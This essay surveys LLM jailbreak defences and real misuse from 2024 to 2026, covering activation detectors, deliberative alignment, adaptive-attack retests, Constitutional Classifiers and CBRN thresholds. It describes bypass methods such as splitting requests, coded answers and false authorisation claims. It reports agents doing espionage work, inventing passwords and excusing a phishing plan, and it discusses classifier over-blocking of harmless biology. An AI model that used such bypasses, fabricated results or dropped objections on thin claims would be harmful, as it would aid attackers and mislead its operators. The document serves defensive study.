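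Other defences only read the activations for signs of a jailbreak. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, from June 2026, first tested four such detectors against attackers who knew exactly how they worked. One of them, HiddenDetect, compares activations in certain layers with a pattern typical of refusals. Adaptive attacks reduced its detection rate to nearly zero. On Vicuna, 90% of the attacks both obtained a harmful answer and escaped detection.

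The paper proposes a detector that follows a prompt through all of the model's layers and records which harmless examples the prompt most resembles at each one. A jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones, while an ordinary prompt stays among harmless ones throughout. On Llama 2, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. An adaptive attack lowered the detection rate to 85% on Vicuna.

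The detector did much better than earlier ones, but the researchers designed the adaptive attack on their own defence, and both models are small and old. False alarms would also be a problem in a large service. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, 100,000 prompts contain 100 jailbreaks. The detector would catch 95 of them but also flag nearly 5,000 ordinary prompts, so only about one alarm in 54 would be real.

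Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, use a model's activations to block jailbreaks as well as detect them. They find the layers where jailbreaks look most different from harmless prompts, then skip those layers when the model answers. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They tested this on a Llama model with its safety training removed, so that its own refusals would not affect the result. The test therefore doesn't measure how much the method would add to a model that already refuses.

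### Reasoning about policy before answering

Ordinary refusal training shows a model examples of good and bad answers and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught the rules directly to its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, has a model reason about the policy and answer, and keeps the good examples. It then removes the policy from these examples and trains on them, so that the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to answers in line with the policy.

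In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help hiding payments from the police. The model decodes the request, identifies the trick, checks the policy and refuses. This addresses mismatched generalisation, because the model can convert an unfamiliar request into a familiar form before deciding whether to comply.

OpenAI reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while also avoiding false refusals. Most earlier defences had improved one while worsening the other. o1's reasoning requires extra computing and makes users wait longer. Xu and colleagues later measured low attack success rates on o1-mini, which supports part of OpenAI's account, although attacks spread over a conversation still often worked. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models trained this way reason robustly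 about safety, and cites evidence that safety training can be surprisingly shallow.

### The retests of October 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work. Some attacks followed the model's gradients, some trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success, and some repeatedly varied the most promising prompts and kept the best. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants. All four approaches use the result of one attempt to improve the next.

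| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts harmful internal states | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injected instructions | 100% |
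| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifies the input | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies the input | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the input | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

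In earlier tests, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The 95% success rate against MELON assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, but an attack without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time. Most successful attacks against StruQ and similar defences imitated system-level instructions, which is an expected weakness in a model that has to judge where its instructions come from.

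On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together solved every task. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the program.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were aimed mainly at jailbreaks. The researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection, and they didn't retest perplexity filters, SmoothLLM or deliberative alignment. The jailbreak results are still hard to dismiss, because Circuit Breakers had been among the most promising defences and this attack used ordinary text, so Schwinn's reservation no longer applied.

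The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers evaluated each one with the test from its original paper. In the search attacks on detectors, the attacker also saw the detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real service does not have to reveal. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of a larger defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

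### Why fixed test sets had misled researchers

Many researchers tested new defences on public collections of old jailbreaks, which had worked on an earlier model but weren't written with the new defence in mind. Researchers could also tune a defence on the same kind of attack they later used to test it. Zou and colleagues, for example, chose the settings for circuit breakers using static attacks from the HarmBench benchmark, then tested the result on HarmBench. The test attacks were new to the model, but none had been adapted to the defence.

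In most of machine learning, a system that does well on a fair sample of cases will probably do well on similar ones, but an attacker looks for cases unlike the sample. A defence that stops 99% of known prompts may therefore offer little protection if the attacker can find the other 1% and use it every time.

Some papers included automated attacks, but these were usually standard programs not adapted to the defence. The AI judges that score the answers can also be wrong, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

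Researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. In 2013, they found that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mistake an image for something else. Many defences followed, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of known attacks. Some defences cleaned up the image first, which disrupted the attack program's calculation of gradients. The attack stalled, so the defence looked secure until someone adjusted the program. The most durable defence was to train the classifier on new attacks generated throughout training, though this protected only against the kinds of attack used and often made the classifier less accurate.

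Jain and colleagues knew this history but thought language might be different. Gradients lead quickly to an attack on an image because its pixels can change by tiny amounts. Words can't change gradually, and the searches of 2023 took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. Their reasoning about gradients has held up fairly well, since Nasr and colleagues still found gradient attacks on language models unreliable. But attackers could do without gradients by having language models or people write and revise the prompts.

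Some researchers had asked for better tests much earlier. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) noted that simple filters and rewriting had held up against the automated attacks of late 2023, and called for adaptive attacks to test them properly. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, a student project from November 2025, Wong, Ng and colleagues still reported "full mitigation" for one of their defences on benchmark datasets.

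### Theoretical limits

Could a better defence ever stop every jailbreak? Two sets of mathematical results suggest that some kinds can't, under particular assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights because the model continues text in a way that fits the preceding text. Each sentence more typical of the bad part than the good part raises the bad part's weight. Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero, however small, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone.

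A simplified calculation shows that reducing α to make the bad behaviour a million times less likely only doubles the length of the prompt needed to bring it out. Suppose each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about 2.7. If α starts at one in a million, about 14 sentences bring the odds to even. If further training reduces α to one in a trillion, it takes about 28.

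The proof assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, that the prompt can be as long as necessary, and that the model's parameters don't change during use. Wolf and colleagues found some support for their assumptions in experiments on LLaMA models. They also proved, under further assumptions, that neither a protective system prompt nor choosing the best of several answers can guarantee good behaviour. But the theorem covers only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to defences elsewhere in the service, such as a separate classifier that blocks the answer or a developer who closes the account after several suspicious sentences.

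The main theorem of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to create but slow to solve. A model with enough computing time can recover the request, while the faster filter can't detect that one is there.

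This theorem is similar to Wei and colleagues' argument that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, but it is more precise. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that there are many different harmless prompts. It also applies to a model built for the proof, which Ball and colleagues admit may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, as in 2016, when a thief exploited a supposedly theoretical flaw to take more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Still, the theorem doesn't establish that any deployed chatbot has the same weakness as the model in the proof.

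Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on filters that check a model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The limit applies only when harm is difficult to recognise, as in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They note that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, an answer filter is easy to build. Working ransomware is probably easier to recognise than such a business plan.

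### What it costs to break a defence

These results don't establish how many resources an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics chips can break it in a day. Neither set of theorems provides an estimate of the resources needed to attack a real service.

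Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence is valuable, even if imperfect, when it greatly increases the effort and resources an attack requires. The argument is strongest for a hosted service, where the attacker has to send each attempt through an account the developer can watch. Suppose a defence raises the number of attempts needed from 20 to 10,000, and the developer closes an account after 50 suspicious requests. The attacker would then need 200 accounts instead of one. On an open-weight model, the same 10,000 attempts would take only computing time.

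Defending models also takes work, since each new model or system prompt may need its own tests and adjustments. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to reduce this work by comparing how 82 models respond to the same prompts. They could identify the most vulnerable models with about 98% fewer test prompts than a full evaluation. Defences tuned for one model also worked better on models that behaved similarly than on others from the same company.

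Attackers can reduce the effort each of them needs by sharing jailbreaks. If 1,000 people use a universal jailbreak that took 10,000 attempts to find, that is an average of ten attempts per person.

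## Safety classifiers and the turn to the most dangerous misuse, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, developers had good reason to doubt they could make a model refuse every harmful request. Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly concentrated on the misuse that could do the most damage, above all help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI kept its safeguards against lesser harms but wanted to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size.

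Safety classifiers became the main tool against the most dangerous misuse because they can stop an answer even after a jailbreak gets past the model's own refusals.

### Why universal jailbreaks became the target

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out what someone without expert training would need from a model to make such a weapon. The model has to help with nearly every question that comes up along the way. Its answers have to be detailed, specific and reliably accurate, because a non-expert can't check them. A jailbreak that unlocks one answer doesn't meet these conditions, but a universal jailbreak could. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call a jailbreak universal only if it reliably obtains highly detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain.

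Biosecurity experts told Anthropic something similar. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails, so a model would mostly contribute through repeated help over a long period. Anthropic therefore did not design its new protections to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent.

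Blocking some of the answers might be enough if an attacker needs a detailed answer at every step of a process. If the process has *N* steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, the chance of getting all of them is 0.6^*N*, which is about 8% for five steps, 0.6% for ten and 0.004% for twenty. Sharma and colleagues took the 60% from their most successful red-teamer and present their own, slightly fuller model only as an illustration.

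The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the attacker needs the model for all of them. But Anthropic's experts also said that these processes often have one or more bottlenecks. An attacker who can do everything except one bottleneck step needs only one good answer, and has a 60% chance of getting it under the same calculation. The case for ignoring narrow jailbreaks is therefore weaker for a partly trained attacker than for a complete novice.

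### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and prohibited content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while prohibited content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals. The permitted list matters because a classifier trained only on prohibited examples would tend to block anything similar.

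A language model without refusal training then generates thousands of requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rewords these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless requests collected from contractors and train two classifiers on the whole set.

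The input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, because a coded answer could get past the second classifier. That one, the output classifier, sees only the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

*p*(*t*) = P(complete answer is harmful | first *t* tokens)

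The system stops the answer as soon as *p*(*t*) exceeds a threshold, so the user can read the answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check on the finished text. But a single high estimate is enough to interrupt a harmless answer.

When developers discover a new danger, they can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. This makes the method much easier to update than refusal training.

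### What the first tests found

Anthropic first tested a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, and 183 actively took part. They tried to find a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten prohibited CBRN questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers estimated that participants spent over 3,000 hours in total, with a central estimate of 4,720.

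Nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. Of 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. Many of the best-scoring attacks relied on innocent-sounding rewordings or very long answers that scored points with the automatic grader, so the researchers think the answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

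The test showed that classifiers could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so few people would want to use it.

Tests of different combinations of safeguards on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts suggest how much the classifiers helped. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Even the model without safety training seldom gave a useful answer, probably because the red-teamers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers.

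Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. They expanded the list of permitted content, used a smaller model for the classifiers and limited the rules to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts.

In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal rate was low partly because the classifiers covered a narrow subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

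The 10,000 prompts included attacks designed to get past classifiers, but none could be adjusted in response to this system. Anthropic ran a harder test in February 2025, when it put a version of the system online for a week and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

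The system held for five days, but in the final two days of the test, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The successful methods were mostly familiar, including ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have retrained them and investigated accounts that kept triggering them. Even so, participants found a universal jailbreak within a week, which invited red-teamers had not done in 3,000 hours against a version that refused far more harmless requests.

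### The thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Classifiers cost money and annoy some users, so developers want them mainly for models that could be seriously dangerous. Developers' safety policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

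Anthropic's threshold for these protections was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the company's similar "High" threshold as meaningful help that would enable novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats.

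In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed the protections, though the company had not established that it crossed the threshold for requiring them. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before they became essential.

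Constitutional Classifiers were central to these protections and at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic said the measures did not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks. It expected people to find new universal ones, so it added several ways to discover them. More powerful classifiers, too slow to use during a conversation, check records afterwards. Outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and specialist companies watch public forums and black markets for them.

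When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. One method is to generate many variations of the attack with a language model and train a classifier on them. This works well against similar attacks but less well against different ones. The patches of 2023 had the same limit.

OpenAI announced its own plans in June 2025. It trains its models to give the general public high-level explanations of legitimate but sensitive subjects such as virology, without step-by-step instructions or help with laboratory problems. Automated monitors can block an answer, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. For its most sophisticated red-teaming, OpenAI paired skilled jailbreakers with biologists, because the jailbreakers often can't tell whether an answer about biology is dangerous and biologists seldom know how to jailbreak a model.

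A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and run code, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5. In both cases, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological risks, praised this caution in its *Risky Business*.

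The evidence was much stronger by 2026. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest and cheapest, as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company's tests showed that Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule this out for Opus 4.

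Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for new ones. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. In one test, teams of experts used the model on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical details mattered.

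Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that this kind of test would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. If he is right, it is better to apply strict safeguards as a precaution, as in 2025, than to wait for a clear result, though some models may not need them.

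### The January 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two weaknesses that further testing had found in the first generation of classifiers. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, so the input classifier detected nothing suspicious. The model could also disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request, which the output classifier did not receive.

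Disguising requests and answers also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of advanced science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49.0% under two of these attacks. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attack scores suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

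The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model had to check every answer.

The second change reduced the compute the system needed. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a large classifier. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, the system can tolerate many false alarms from it. Suppose the small classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses three. Running the small one on everything and the large one on 10% of exchanges takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange, less than half the three units needed to run the large one on everything. Cunningham and colleagues used roughly these proportions, and more efficient software reduced compute further.

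In the final version, a probe replaces the small classifier. A probe is a simple formula that reads the main model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one strange word doesn't trigger it. They also give most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe isn't penalised for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

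For one open-weight model, the researchers calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifiers. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines its score with the score from a larger exchange classifier, giving the two almost equal weight.

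The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
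| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Relative to the first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

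The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began in December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the first-generation system, which suggests that much of the improvement came before the new design. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

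Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. This is the lowest rate of discovery in the table, but the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The results suggest that the new system is harder to break, but they don't prove that it is several times harder.

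Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort. A similar effort might also defeat the final system, even though it adds the probe.

Even an accurate classifier gives no protection when it is switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

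### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier makes more wrong blocks than right ones if harmful conversations are rare enough. Suppose that 10 of every million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

- Correct blocks: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Wrong blocks: 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2% of the blocks are correct, and about 53 harmless conversations are interrupted for every harmful one.

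The 95% is close to the first generation's result on synthetic attacks, and the 0.05% is the successor's refusal rate. The 10 in a million is an assumption. If the true number were 100 in a million, the classifier would correctly block 95 requests and still wrongly block about 500.

Better detection hardly changes this ratio. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% adds 0.4 correct blocks per million conversations, while halving the false alarm rate spares 250 legitimate users from being blocked. The two-stage design is so useful because it reduces false alarms. In Anthropic's trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or 55,000 exchanges per million. Refusing all of those would be intolerable, but the second stage reduced the number of refusals to about 500.

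Missed attacks still add up in a large service. At the same rates, a billion conversations would include 10,000 harmful ones, and the classifier would miss 500 of them. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI as saying that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough. He wanted "near perfection", with human monitoring to catch what the automated systems missed. A classifier with these error rates can't meet that standard by itself.

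The successor places a small burden on most legitimate users. It wrongly blocks 0.05% of conversations, or one in 2,000, so someone who has ten conversations a day would be interrupted about once every 200 days.

But false alarms are not evenly distributed, so a low average can hide a serious problem for the scientists who might benefit most from the model. If 1% of conversations concern biology and all the wrong blocks occur there, an overall rate of 0.05% means that 5% of biology conversations are wrongly blocked. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers' effect on refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for general traffic.

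The clearest example is Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and similar classifiers for cybersecurity. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That could still mean tens of thousands of interruptions per million sessions, a hundred times the successor's rate. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the excessive blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

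Anthropic replied that the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. In the example, if letting a harmful conversation through costs *H* and blocking a harmless one costs *C*, the classifier is worthwhile when

9.5 × *H* > 500 × *C*

or when *H* is more than about 53 times *C*. Suppose that one harmful conversation in 100,000 leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Letting through such a conversation then costs a tenth of a life on average, which easily outweighs a few minutes' annoyance for 53 people.

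The argument is weaker when *C* is large or *H* is small. A wrong block may delay a student by a few minutes, but repeated blocks could delay work on a vaccine, which can also lead to deaths. *H* also has to be the additional harm the model makes possible. If an attacker could get the same help from an open-weight model, blocking the conversation prevents much less harm. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 offers capabilities unavailable elsewhere is therefore essential to its case, and it will become less true as other models improve.

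Anthropic also argued that the realistic alternative to broad blocking was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Blocked users still got an answer from the weaker Opus 5. This fallback makes a wrong block less of a problem for everyday questions, but it helps less when a researcher needs the stronger model.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results became much more likely to get through, which suggests that much of the original burden could have been avoided, at least with more time. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research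 or drug development.

Outside measurements also suggest strict refusals persisted for some biology questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of a set of harmless biology prompts, some borderline, until early November, when the figure rose to 57%.

For professional work, developers increasingly check who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos and its looser safeguards. Harmful requests should be much rarer among vetted researchers than among the public, but an attacker who gets through the vetting or takes over a researcher's account faces weaker safeguards. Vetting also does little for a capable student or independent researcher who has no organisation to apply through.

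## Real misuse and models that act, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI designed their strongest classifiers to counter a danger they had to estimate in advance. Most of the misuse that investigators documented in 2025 and 2026 was more ordinary: hacking, fraud, propaganda and some weapons work. Much of it involved agents, which are models that use tools. An agent can run a command, read the result and decide what to do next, often for hours without human help.

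### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how the group used Claude Code, a coding agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

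The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude it was part of a defensive test. Their software also split the campaign into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate copies of Claude that couldn't see the overall purpose.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes supervising. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

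Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that few of the attacks succeeded and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reported doubts about how autonomous the operation had been.

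Anthropic has fairly strong evidence that the jailbreak worked, because it could read what the group asked Claude to do, but weaker evidence about how much Claude mattered. The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the labour, which Anthropic inferred from the speed and volume of requests, and outsiders can't check it. A well-resourced state group might also have broken into some of the same networks without Claude.

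### Later cases from developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and this time includes indicators of compromise for several of them. In one case, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and breached at least 14 of them. The activist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. In another case, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

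Other developers have reported misuse. Google describes a suspected Chinese group that used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, from researching targets to removing data.

Developers publish the cases they consider most notable and can only describe misuse they have caught, so their reports don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in this period, apart from one attempt by another AI company to copy the models' abilities. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 was also available for only the last part of the period.

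### What attackers typed

In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, analysed attackers' prompts in logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Coding agents keep a log of prompts on the user's machine, and hackers had accidentally exposed some of these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

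Talos reports that "most of the time" a user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Users said they owned the system they were attacking, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a programme that pays for reports of security flaws. Some split the work over several sessions. Others saved a general claim of authorisation in the agent's memory, so that it applied to every later session. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks.

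One operator wanted to email a huge list of addresses about an "account update". The model objected that many recipients had never had an account and called the plan close to phishing. When the operator claimed that the addresses came from the site's former users, the model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for evidence that the claim was false.

Some refusals held, including one model's refusal to run an attack program against a working website without written authorisation. In another case, a model resisted only after it had written the basic software for flooding websites with traffic. The user, who understood little about programming, already seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could send the traffic.

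Talos doesn't report how many logs it collected or how often each method worked, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate from its findings. The sample overrepresents people who carelessly exposed their logs, and more careful attackers may use better techniques. People who give up after the first refusal leave little to study, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. Talos also had trouble telling some criminals from legitimate security testers.

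The models couldn't check who owned a website either, and training them to resist ciphers and strange text doesn't help them do so.

### Terrorist groups

The most detailed evidence on terrorist groups comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions used AI for planning, weapons and reviewing attacks afterwards. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

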